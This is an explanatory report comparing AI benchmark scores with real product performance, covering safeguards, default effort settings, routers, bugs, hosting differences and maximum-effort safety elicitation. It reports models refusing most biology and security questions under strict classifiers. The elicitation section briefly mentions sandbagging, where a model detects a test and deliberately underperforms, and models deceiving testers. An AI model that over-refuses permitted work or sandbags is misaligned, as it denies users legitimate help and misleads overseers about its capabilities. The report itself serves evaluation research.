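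None of the three rules works if the tester cannot tell when a safeguard is active. Fable 5 originally had safeguards to keep it from helping rival AI developers. These changed the model's abilities while it was running, without any notice to the user, so a tester would have recorded an ordinary wrong answer. After AI researchers objected, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make these safeguards visible. Within days of the launch, it replaced them with a switch to an Opus model.

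Anthropic's data retention rule also limited independent testing. The company required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. ARC Prize declined to run its official tests under this rule because doing so would have exposed its private puzzles.

### GPT-6 Astra without its safeguards

OpenAI's most prominent cybersecurity score for GPT-6 Astra, 100% on ExploitBench, came from a test without production safeguards, as did its 42.4% on ExploitGym. In both benchmarks, a model must turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI wanted to measure the limits of the model's abilities, which it could not do if the model refused the tasks.

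The version of Astra that OpenAI released in September 2026 could help customers find and fix security flaws in code, but it refused to write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that an attack works. OpenAI planned to relax this restriction for security professionals over the following weeks. OpenAI's results table has no ExploitBench score for the released version. Since every ExploitBench task requires an exploit, an ordinary customer who ran the benchmark at launch would probably have scored close to zero. In the API, OpenAI's safety checks stop a task instead of passing it to a weaker model, so no weaker model's answers would have raised the score.

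Customers can still learn something about the permitted work from the 100% score. A model has to understand a flaw in detail to build an exploit, and that understanding should also help it repair the code. But finding flaws and writing good repairs are different skills from building exploits, so customers who need them would learn more from a test of reviewing and patching code with the safeguards on.

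OpenAI handled Fable's refusals differently across benchmarks in the same announcement. On HealthBench Professional, it let Claude Opus 5 answer the questions that Fable 5.1 refused. It left both Fable models out of three life-science benchmarks because they refused most of the questions. For ExploitGym, it put Mythos's scores in the Fable columns, with a footnote. The table therefore lists a score of 30.4% for Fable 5.1 on work that Fable's classifiers are meant to block. In Anthropic's own cyber tests, with the fallback switched off, Fable 5 made no progress.

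Using the Mythos scores makes the ExploitGym row a fairer comparison, because Astra also ran without production safeguards. The row is useful for comparing the abilities of the underlying models, but of little use to a customer choosing a product for security work.

Testing a model without safeguards can also make it look worse than the product. OpenAI tested how often its models caused unintended harm in computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 22.0% by itself and 4.3% with Auto-review, a Codex feature that checks an agent's actions. For Astra, the rates were 2.4% and 1.8%. Sol's 22.0% therefore overstates the risk for a Codex user who has Auto-review switched on.

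### Who meets the safeguards

In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that the model's performance in those sessions was effectively the same as Mythos 5's. Results on general work support this. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differed by half a point on SWE-bench Verified. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, Fable 5's score on its overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. For a typical user, the safeguards explain very little of the gap between headline scores and everyday performance.

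An average over all sessions can hide a very different experience in particular fields. Suppose that 2% of sessions are about biology and 2% about computer security, and that the safeguards intervene in 95% of both. If they also intervene by mistake in 1% of all other sessions, the overall rate is

0.02 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 4.8%

These shares are invented, but they fit Anthropic's figure. In this example, a biologist almost never gets an answer from Fable 5 alone. There is good evidence that fallbacks are concentrated in certain fields. Anthropic said that Fable 5 would fall back on most biology and chemistry requests, and Vals AI found that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

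Counting sessions also doesn't show the effect of their length. If each request has an independent 0.5% chance of triggering a classifier, a session with three requests has a 1.5% chance of at least one fallback, while a session with 100 requests has a 39% chance. People who give agents long jobs would therefore see fallbacks in more of their sessions than people who ask a few short questions. Material that the user did not write can also trigger a classifier. Anthropic says that the classifiers for the later models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which have a similar system, also review files, web search results and other content that the model reads.

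A stricter classifier can lower a score even if the underlying model stays the same. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in July after a suspension, it added a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests. Mercor, which runs the software engineering benchmark APEX-SWE, retested the model and found that its score had fallen by roughly 10 points, to 54.8%. Opus 4.8, the fallback model to which flagged requests were diverted, had scored 45.3%. If the diverted tasks were typical of the benchmark, the drop would mean that Opus 4.8 had handled about half of all the tasks. Scores on Mercor's tests of other professional work hardly changed.

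In biology, by contrast, the restrictions eased after launch. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. People with questions about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most. Anthropic continued to send requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, by then the fallback model, and said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. For researchers in those fields without special access, Opus 5's biology scores would have been a better guide than Mythos 5's.

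## Default settings, routing and changes after release

Unlike safeguards, which affect few ordinary requests, default settings affect nearly everyone. They determine which model answers and how long it reasons unless the user changes them.

A customer's plan determines which models are available, and an employer can narrow the choice. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, for example, Enterprise customers had no access until an administrator switched it on. The same model name can refer to different versions in an app and in the API. A product uses its default effort level until the user changes it, and it may switch to another model when the user reaches a usage limit. Some products also have a router, software that examines each request and chooses a model or an effort level for it.

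### ChatGPT's August 2026 update

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's everyday model, GPT-5.5 Instant. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), users on the free plan and the low-priced Go plan would get GPT-5.6 Luna by default, with unlimited text chats and a "Think" button for harder questions. Plus and Pro subscribers got a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol and an effort slider. Android Authority lists the slider's levels as Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro.

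OpenAI tuned the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation and released it only in ordinary chats. It kept the older version in Codex and in Work, a separate part of ChatGPT. Both versions had the same name, so a subscriber who used GPT-5.6 Sol in a chat and then in Codex was using two different models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the system card for the new versions, distinguishes them by month of release, July or August.

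A month later, OpenAI's announcement of Astra compared it with Sol. According to a footnote, "Sol" there means the version in the API, Codex and Work, and the version in ordinary chats is "slightly different". Scores on HealthBench Professional, the test of medical answers, give some idea of the difference. The first two scores in this table come from the Astra announcement and the others from the August system card. All are adjusted for answer length.

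| Model | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, headline score | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same results table | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August chat version | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August default for free users | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they replaced | 38.4% |

A free user who read the Astra announcement in September would have seen a score 19.3 points higher than the plan's default model achieved. The update had still improved free users' answers, since Luna scored 5.7 points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant.

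The 6.5-point difference between the two Sol scores probably has several causes. The versions differ, and the higher score is the best result across all effort levels. The August system card doesn't give the effort level for its health tests, but it compares the new models with Instant ones, so its health scores probably come from the quickest setting.

### Defaults at Anthropic and Google

Some default effort settings are close to the maximum, so people who keep them get a lot of reasoning. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gave the defaults for Claude Code, its coding agent, as xhigh for Claude Opus 4.7 and high for all other models.

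Other models do no reasoning unless the customer asks for it. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2026) tested models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosting companies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 26B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini returned no reasoning tokens at the default settings. OpenAI's later GPT-6.1 Sol defaults to medium reasoning effort, so defaults can differ between models from the same company.

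### How many people choose more reasoning

Few people used reasoning models when they had to pick one from a menu. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that before GPT-5 came out, less than 1% of free users and 7% of $20-a-month Plus subscribers had used a reasoning model on a typical day. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) linked the low usage to GPT-5's muted reception, arguing that most people had never used AI to its fullest extent.

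Within days of GPT-5's launch, the share of people using reasoning had risen to 7% of free users and 24% of Plus subscribers, according to Altman's post, quoted in Willison (2025). GPT-5 had a router that could choose reasoning for the user. People's questions can't have become that much harder in a few days, so many users had probably been getting quick answers only because they never opened the model menu. Some of the increase may also have come from people trying out the new model.

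Users also tend to keep the default effort. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium in March 2026, it added a notice at startup and a visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that testing at its lowest settings captures "the vast majority of usage".

None of these figures gives the share of requests at each effort level, which is w(c) in the formula for U. Altman counted people who used a reasoning model at least once in a day, regardless of how many requests each person sent.

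### What an average over users can hide

Suppose we did know the shares. A model scores 50% on a benchmark at its lowest setting, 70% at a middle setting and 85% at maximum effort, and the developer publishes 85%. The shares here are invented:

| Setting | Score | Share of requests | Score × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 50% | 80% | 40.00 |
| Middle | 70% | 15% | 10.50 |
| Maximum | 85% | 5% | 4.25 |
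| All requests | | 100% | 54.75 |

The average is 54.75%, so the gap is 30.25 points. No individual request has that average score, and someone who never switches from the lowest setting gets 50%.

This calculation assumes that people bring the same mix of questions to every setting. In practice, they may use the lowest setting to reword an email and save maximum effort for a difficult proof. Suppose the model's success rates on the tasks people actually bring are as follows:

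| Tasks people do at | Share | Success at the setting used | Success at maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 80% | 92% | 95% |
| Middle | 15% | 75% | 82% |
| Maximum | 5% | 60% | 60% |

Users now succeed 87.85% of the time, which is above the headline score. They would succeed 91.3% of the time if they used maximum effort for everything, so their choice of settings lowers their success rate by only 3.45 points. They might accept that in exchange for faster answers. The 54.75% figure is the success rate the model would have if people brought the benchmark's questions to the product and chose settings without regard to difficulty.

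The second calculation is also limited, because it assumes that people recognise their hard tasks and change the setting. If they leave the hardest 5% at the lowest setting, the model succeeds on 20% of those tasks instead of 60%. The overall average falls by only 2 points, but users lose two-thirds of their successes on the hardest tasks. The figures from 2025 suggest that leaving hard tasks at the lowest setting was common, at least while users had to select reasoning from a menu.

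### Comparing models with the effort left unset

When a tester leaves the effort setting out of every request, each model runs at the default its developer chose. These defaults differ, so omitting the setting does not treat all models alike.

Gull and colleagues measured the effect with EngTrace, a benchmark of engineering problems. It has 150 templates, each of which can generate the same kind of problem with different numbers, and the researchers used 15 problems from each. They gave 2,250 problems to eleven models. At the default settings, seven of the models reasoned and four did not. Three of those four have an optional reasoning setting, so the researchers ran them again at medium effort:

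| Model | Score at default | Score at medium | Median output tokens at default | Median output tokens at medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.2% | 96.9% | 632 | 1,256 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.2% | 94.2% | 797 | 5,556 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.8% | 91.7% | 653 | 1,485 |

GPT-5.4 mini rose from tenth place at its default setting to fifth at medium effort. At its default it scored below Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-2507, which has no reasoning mode and scored 89.9%, but at medium it was 7 points ahead. Gull and colleagues use the medium-effort results for their main comparison and call the settings "matched", but the models used different amounts of computing, since Gemma's typical answer at medium was more than four times as long as GPT-5.4 mini's.

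The medium-effort scores are a better guide to what the models can do, but a developer who plans to leave the effort setting blank should still look at the default scores, because they show the performance that developer will get.

QuoteBench found a similar problem with larger models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QuoteBench*, asked models to write commands for Bash, a program that runs typed instructions on a computer. In the main condition, a second program inserted the command between double quotation marks before running it, so a misplaced quotation mark or dollar sign could ruin the result. The researchers told the models about this extra step, then checked whether each command had done its job. Each model made one attempt at 56 tasks:

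| Model | Unset | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 91.1% | 92.9% | 98.2% | 98.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.3% | 60.7% | 91.1% | 96.4% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.1% | 39.3% | 48.2% | 50.0% | 62.5% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 91.1% | 100% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.4% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% | – | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 were one task apart when effort was left unset, but Sol solved 17 more tasks than Opus 5 when both were set to low. Opus 4.8 would have scored 57.1% for a customer who left the setting blank and 94.6% in a headline result at maximum effort.

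Li and colleagues matched each unset score to the nearest labelled one. Sol's default resembled low, Opus 5's resembled medium and Opus 4.8's resembled xhigh. This matching is a poor way to work out which effort level a model was using. For example, the default for Opus 5 is high, but its unset score was four tasks below its score at high. That gap could be chance, since there were only 56 tasks and the tests were run on different dates. GPT-5.5's scores hardly differ between low and high, so its unset score gives almost no information about the setting.

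Gemini 3.1 Pro performed worse with no effort level set than at any labelled level, but the default may not be the cause. The researchers limited the runs with no level set to 4,096 output tokens, which probably cut some answers short, because the model averaged more than 5,000 tokens in the runs without this limit.

### Routers, bugs and new instructions

The performance users get can change after release even when the developer announces no new model. In the formula for U, a new default or router changes the weights w(c), while a bug or a new system prompt changes the scores S(c).

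GPT-5's launch on 7 August 2025 is an example of a change in the weights. People had previously switched by hand between quick and reasoning models, and GPT-5 was supposed to choose the right approach for each request (9to5Mac, 2025). The next day, Altman announced that the "autoswitcher" had been broken for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". In the same post, which Willison (2025) reproduces, he said that OpenAI was also adjusting which requests got reasoning. OpenAI promised to show which model was answering and to make it easier to turn on reasoning by hand.

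A broken router can cause a large drop in the average score even when both models work perfectly. Suppose a quick model scores 50% and a reasoning model scores 80%. A router that sends a random 30% of requests to the reasoning model gives an average of 59%. A working router should do better than that, because it is designed to pick the requests that need reasoning. If the router fails and sends everything to the quick model, the average is 50%. A tester who requested the reasoning model by name would have measured 80% both before and after the failure.

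In the same month, Claude users began complaining about worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes the problem to three infrastructure bugs. A lowered effort setting was not among the causes, and Anthropic wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests from 5 August. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Later messages from the same person usually went there too, so some users had a bad experience for a long time while others noticed nothing.

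The second bug occasionally made the model produce tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third, in software that helps select the next token, could remove the most probable token from consideration. These two bugs did not affect other companies' platforms, and the routing bug never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service.

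A lowered default was one of the causes of the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic found three separate changes:

| Change | Dates | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

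Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff". It doesn't estimate how much each of the three changes contributed to the complaints, but when it began investigating them in early March, only the lower default was in effect.

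The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, but it deleted reasoning at every later turn. Claude therefore kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 handicaps models in a similar way. The third change added an instruction to keep final replies to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

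Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is consistent with what it reported, since the trained parameters stayed the same, but a deliberate product decision still gave many customers worse results. The changes did not affect the API, so anyone who had rerun Anthropic's published benchmarks through it in March would have found nothing wrong.

### The same open model at different hosts

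Any company with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, so many hosts can sell access to the same model. Results can differ between hosts because of faulty software, lower limits on answer length or lost settings, as happened with gpt-oss. A host can also save money by storing each parameter in fewer bits, which makes the parameters less precise.

OpenRouter spread most of EngTrace's requests over several hosts. The hosts did not all get the same problems, so Gull and colleagues compared each host's score with the model's average on the same templates. Of the 39 combinations of model and host, 21 had at least 20 templates for this comparison, and their scores ranged from 2.5 points below the model's average to 2.1 points above it.

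Raw scores would have been misleading. One host of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, scored 26.7% on the 15 problems it received, while the model scored 95.0% overall. But on the same five templates, the host was only 2 points below the model's average, so it seems to have received problems that GLM-5.3 usually failed wherever it ran. Most of the host's failures were responses with no readable answer. Fifteen responses are too few to judge the host.

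The small differences are reassuring for customers of these hosts, but not for customers of the cheapest hosts, because every open-model host in the test stored each parameter with at least 8 bits.

### Detecting a change from outside

In both Anthropic incidents, users complained before the company's tests found the cause. Early complaints are weak evidence, because some users are always disappointed and a model's answers vary even when nothing has changed. A better method is to send the same questions before and after a suspected change, or to two hosts, and compare the scores question by question.

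EngTrace's method gives an idea of how many questions this takes. If s is the standard deviation of the differences between two sets of scores and n is the number of templates, the test can reliably detect a difference of about

2.80 × s / √n

"Reliably" means that the test would detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time, and would give a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. If s is 20 points, 150 templates are enough to detect a 4.6-point difference. Detecting a 3-point drop takes about 350 templates.

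A fault that affects few requests is much harder to find. Suppose a model normally scores 80% but scores 60% on requests that go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the average falls by 0.16 points, and a tester would need about 122,500 templates to detect the drop at the same s. If 16% are affected, the average falls by 3.2 points and about 300 templates are enough. These calculations assume that the tester's requests are a fair sample. If a service keeps sending each customer to the same server, a tester with one account may see the fault in every answer or in none.

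Many APIs report how many tokens a model spent on reasoning, so a customer can check whether a higher effort setting has any effect without grading the answers. In QuoteBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave identical replies, averaging about 20 tokens, at all four effort levels, so the setting apparently did nothing in those requests. The model did reason on every problem at medium effort in EngTrace, which used a different route and may have used a slightly different version.

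It is harder to show that a host has secretly substituted a smaller or compressed model. With an open-weight model, an auditor can run the published parameters and compare the answers with the host's. EngTrace's comparison of hosts is a partial audit of this kind. It would reveal a host whose model was much worse than the others, but it compares each host with the average across hosts, not with a separately verified copy, so it would miss a change that every host made. The comparison also has little power when one host supplies nearly all the responses, as with Kimi K3, for which a single company supplied 2,231 of 2,250.

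A lower score also doesn't show whether the cause is a substituted model, compression, a shorter answer limit or an ignored setting. A dishonest host could recognise questions from a well-known benchmark and send only those to the genuine model. This is harder when the questions are private and resemble ordinary traffic.

Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model, so they can only compare its answers with ones they saved before the change, along with the settings and date. Li and colleagues treat the date of their requests as part of the result, because a company can change a hosted model without changing its name. Even a careful record of API answers can miss changes in an app. After the 2026 complaints, Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code.

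## Why safety tests use maximum effort

Most customers keep a model's default settings, but people who want to misuse it can change them. Developers and government institutes therefore run separate tests of whether a model could give serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. These tests depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Raising the reasoning effort to the maximum is one part of elicitation. Testers also raise the token budget, improve the prompts and tools, and remove safeguards. Sometimes they fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the kind of task in the test.

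The argument for it has three premises:

1. A determined misuser can pay for more computation than an ordinary customer uses.
2. Missing a dangerous capability costs more than a false alarm.
3. Methods for getting more out of a model improve after its release.

If these assumptions are true, tests of dangerous capabilities should measure the most a model can do. A score at default settings may be accurate for ordinary customers, but it would understate what the model can do for the people safety testers worry about.

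### The evidence for each premise

Many people who would misuse a model can afford the extra computation. In March 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave models unusually large budgets on cyber tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. At the higher limit, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Raising the budget also takes no special skill, according to AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. On those longer scenarios, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%.

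The claim about costs can be written as a simple rule. Let p be the chance that a model has a dangerous capability, m the cost of missing it and f the cost of adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Adding the safeguards is worthwhile if p × m is greater than (1 − p) × f, or

p > f / (f + m)

If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, safeguards are worthwhile once p exceeds about 2%. The ratio is invented, and false alarms also do harm. For example, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, biologists lost the use of a model that could have helped them.

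Underestimating a model's danger is worse than overestimating it, but that alone doesn't justify testing at maximum effort. A developer could also be cautious by testing at ordinary settings and lowering the score that counts as dangerous. This would work if extra computation helped all models about equally, but it helps newer models more.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this with an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. AISI recorded how many tokens each successful attempt used, so it could calculate what the success rate would have been under a lower limit. For the leading models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on narrow cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The higher limit also widened the gap between newer and older models, and progress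 among models from the past year looked about 60% faster. A correction for the token limit based on last year's models would therefore be too small for this year's.

These horizons depend on a fitted curve, and AISI has noted elsewhere that its tasks are too short to show how sharply reliability falls on longer ones, so the 14-hour estimate is probably less certain than the 2-hour one. The benefit of a larger token budget is much clearer. On one simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

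Better methods can also appear after a model is released. The memory settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games became known only after ARC Prize had published a much lower official score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, warns that such a discovery could reveal that a developer released a model without sufficient safeguards. A company that hosts its own model can add safeguards later, but no developer can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Falling prices have a similar effect, since computing that only a few organisations can afford this year may be cheap in two years.

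Elicitation is also useful apart from the risk of misuse. A model may do badly on a test because somebody trained it to fail, or because it detects the test and deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning and other efforts to raise the score can help uncover an ability that an ordinary test would miss.

### Unrealistic budgets and exaggerated risks

One objection is that nobody has an unlimited budget, and Google DeepMind's paper largely agrees. Elicitation has no natural stopping point, because there is always some further way to improve a model's performance. The paper describes using more effort than a real attacker would as "likely too conservative". It sets the standard at the amount of enhancement that a motivated bad actor would carry out, but doesn't specify how much that is.

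Developers have tried to write this standard into their safety policies. One framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for testers to extrapolate from their own resources to those of the relevant threat actors. The reviewers gave this part of the framework 75% and wanted it to state the resources it assumes those actors have. Without that estimate, outsiders can't tell whether a test was too weak or needlessly expensive.

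The cost of large token budgets is easy to overestimate. Crosley's blog post *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* mentions an early estimate of $12,500 for an attempt with 100 million tokens, based on the output price of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Crosley, AISI later priced runs of this length at about $85 each for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. These models are cheaper than Mythos, but much of the difference probably comes from the lower price of text that the model has already processed. Testing becomes expensive when such runs are repeated over many tasks.

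A misuser wouldn't always choose the largest budget. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In an example from AISI, a model's success rate might rise from 5% with a limit of 2 million tokens to 30% with a limit of 50 million. If every attempt used its whole budget, a success would take 40 million tokens on average at the lower limit and 167 million at the higher one. Many short attempts would then be cheaper, except on tasks that no short attempt can solve. To cover both possibilities, a tester needs results at several budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the high end of the range is informative about well-resourced actors and the low end about misuse by people with less money.

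Testers can also stop when more tokens no longer help, but that point varies widely by task. McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the usual budget on SWE-Bench Pro, to 30 million tokens, and the average score rose by only 0.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points.

The other main objection is that a high score can exaggerate practical risk. A real attacker has to avoid detection, and someone trying to make a weapon needs materials and practical skill as well as correct answers. Crosley notes that AISI's simulated networks are undefended, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) says evaluators should explain why reaching a given capability level would make a particular threat more likely.

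This objection is a good reason to interpret high scores carefully, but it doesn't support testing at lower effort. A model that fails an easy version of a task after extensive elicitation is unlikely to manage the real task. If it succeeds, it may still fail in practice, which testers can check with further tests under more realistic conditions. But if the first test is too weak, it could miss the capability, and testers would have no reason to run the others.

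### Two effort settings in one system card

According to the system card for its August 2026 ChatGPT models, OpenAI measures dangerous capabilities at maximum effort. It uses the lowest effort setting available in the product to test for disallowed content, meaning replies that its policies forbid, and for its other tests of everyday safety, such as those on mental health.

OpenAI runs capability tests at the setting likely to give the highest score, because the more serious mistake there is to conclude that a model can't do something it can. In disallowed-content tests, it is more serious to conclude that a model behaves well when many users would see it behave badly. OpenAI says it uses the lowest setting for these tests because that setting covers most usage. The lowest setting is probably also the stricter choice, because OpenAI trains its models to use their reasoning to follow its policies,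 and a model that answers at once has less chance to detect a problem.

The lowest effort setting may not be the worst case. Longer reasoning can lower performance on some tasks, and a harmful answer given at maximum effort might be more useful to the person asking. A developer could check by also running part of the disallowed-content test at higher settings.

Safety testers also choose scoring rules that avoid underestimating capabilities. In a multiple-choice test of practical biology knowledge, OpenAI reports a second score that counts every refusal and every incomplete safe answer as a success. GPT-5.6 Luna reached 82.97% this way, above OpenAI's 80% warning level. OpenAI uses this score to assess what the model might know if somebody got past its refusals, whereas Vals AI counted Fable 5's refusals as failures because it was assessing how useful the product was.

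In OpenAI's simulated cyberattacks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 trials. A model with only a 5% chance per trial would still pass 56% of the time, since 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 0.56. A model that fails may still be able to complete the scenario, since one with a 17% chance per trial would fail all 16 about one time in twenty. Results are also uneven across versions. GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.5 passed one scenario that GPT-5.4 and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol failed.

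OpenAI doesn't let any single result decide how it classifies a model. Sol scored 44.1% on one biology test, below the warning level of 54%, but exceeded the warning levels on the other three tests in that group. OpenAI therefore treated it as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, which requires stronger safeguards.

### An upper bound and a lower bound

At the start of the August card, OpenAI writes that it tests at maximum effort to get "an upper bound of capabilities". Later it writes that its evaluations are "a lower bound for potential capabilities". OpenAI is comparing the same score with different things, so the two statements are compatible.

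Let D be the model's score at its default setting, T the best score in OpenAI's tests, and Q the best score that anyone could ever get from the model, including with tools and methods that nobody has invented yet. Normally,

D ≤ T ≤ Q

A maximum-effort test score is an upper bound on the performance ordinary users get by default and a lower bound on the model's full potential. For example, a model might score 40% by default and 60% in OpenAI's test, while a skilled team could raise its score to 75%.

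The lower bound is more reliable than the upper bound. Barring luck in the test, T can't exceed Q, because whatever OpenAI achieved is achievable. But D can exceed T. Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at high effort rather than max, and a customer may have a better harness than the tester. "Upper bound" is therefore best understood as OpenAI's aim. A score just below a warning level is weak evidence that the model can't be pushed above it.

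Selection bias, which misleads customers, adds a margin of caution to a safety test. The margin is usually too small to replace proper elicitation.

### From test failures to production failures

OpenAI's disallowed-content tests probably show far more failures than users encounter. OpenAI built the prompts around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and it tests the model without the product's other safeguards. It does this to check that the model's own behaviour is good enough, so that the product doesn't depend entirely on filters.

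Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer to 1% of requests, and a filter misses 10% of forbidden answers. If the filter's misses are independent of what made the model fail, users see forbidden answers to 0.1% of requests. But if the same cleverly worded requests fool both the model and the filter, the filter might miss half of the forbidden answers, and the rate would be 0.5%. This is why OpenAI trains its models' refusals in biology separately from its classifiers. To estimate the product's failure rate well, a tester needs to know both the model's failure rate and how often the filters catch those particular failures.

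In simulated conversations about self-harm, the August version of Sol did significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users. The simulated users were deliberately adversarial, which could explain the difference, but a limited trial can also miss rare failures. OpenAI planned to keep monitoring after launch.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a more direct way to estimate how a model behaves in ordinary use. Before release, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic to GPT-5.2 Thinking and removed information identifying the users. It replaced the last reply in each with a new one from GPT-5.4 Thinking, then used automatic labelling to find replies that broke its policies. For harassment, it estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would comply and about one in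 2,100 would not.

OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because this test also left out the product's other safeguards. The test's results may still be inaccurate, because the earlier replies in each conversation came from GPT-5.2 and people may ask a new model for different things. OpenAI also acknowledges that the full context of a production conversation is hard to reconstruct.

Rare failures are particularly hard to count. At a rate of 0.0466%, a random sample would need about 215,000 conversations to contain 100 violations. If the automatic labels wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 2,000, the false alarms would outnumber the true violations. The method is therefore probably less precise than the four decimal places imply. OpenAI uses the estimates mainly to look for large increases from one model to the next, which is a more modest use and sensible because many of the errors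 should affect both models similarly.

### What the EU requires of elicitation

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on the developers of the most advanced models. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the signatories. On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties, and it sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

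The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits signatories to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They must minimise the risk that they underestimate a model's capabilities or that the model deceives its testers, for example by adapting the computation, tools, prompts and fine-tuning. Elicitation must at least match what relevant misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model, including the software around it.

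A single run at maximum effort in a plain harness might therefore fall short on both counts, because a misuser could fine-tune the model and a customer might use it inside a product with much better tools. But the code doesn't require unlimited effort. It defines elicitation as a way to measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained", which is close to Google DeepMind's standard.

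Test teams must have enough computation for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. They must also have access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, but doesn't specify an adequate computing budget in tokens or money. This allows budgets to grow with the models, but makes it harder for a regulator to show that a particular test was too small.

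Another part of the code, on attacks against developers' own systems, describes a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. This definition wasn't written for elicitation, but it gives some idea of scale. A group with that budget could afford around 100,000 attempts at AISI's average of $10 a run.

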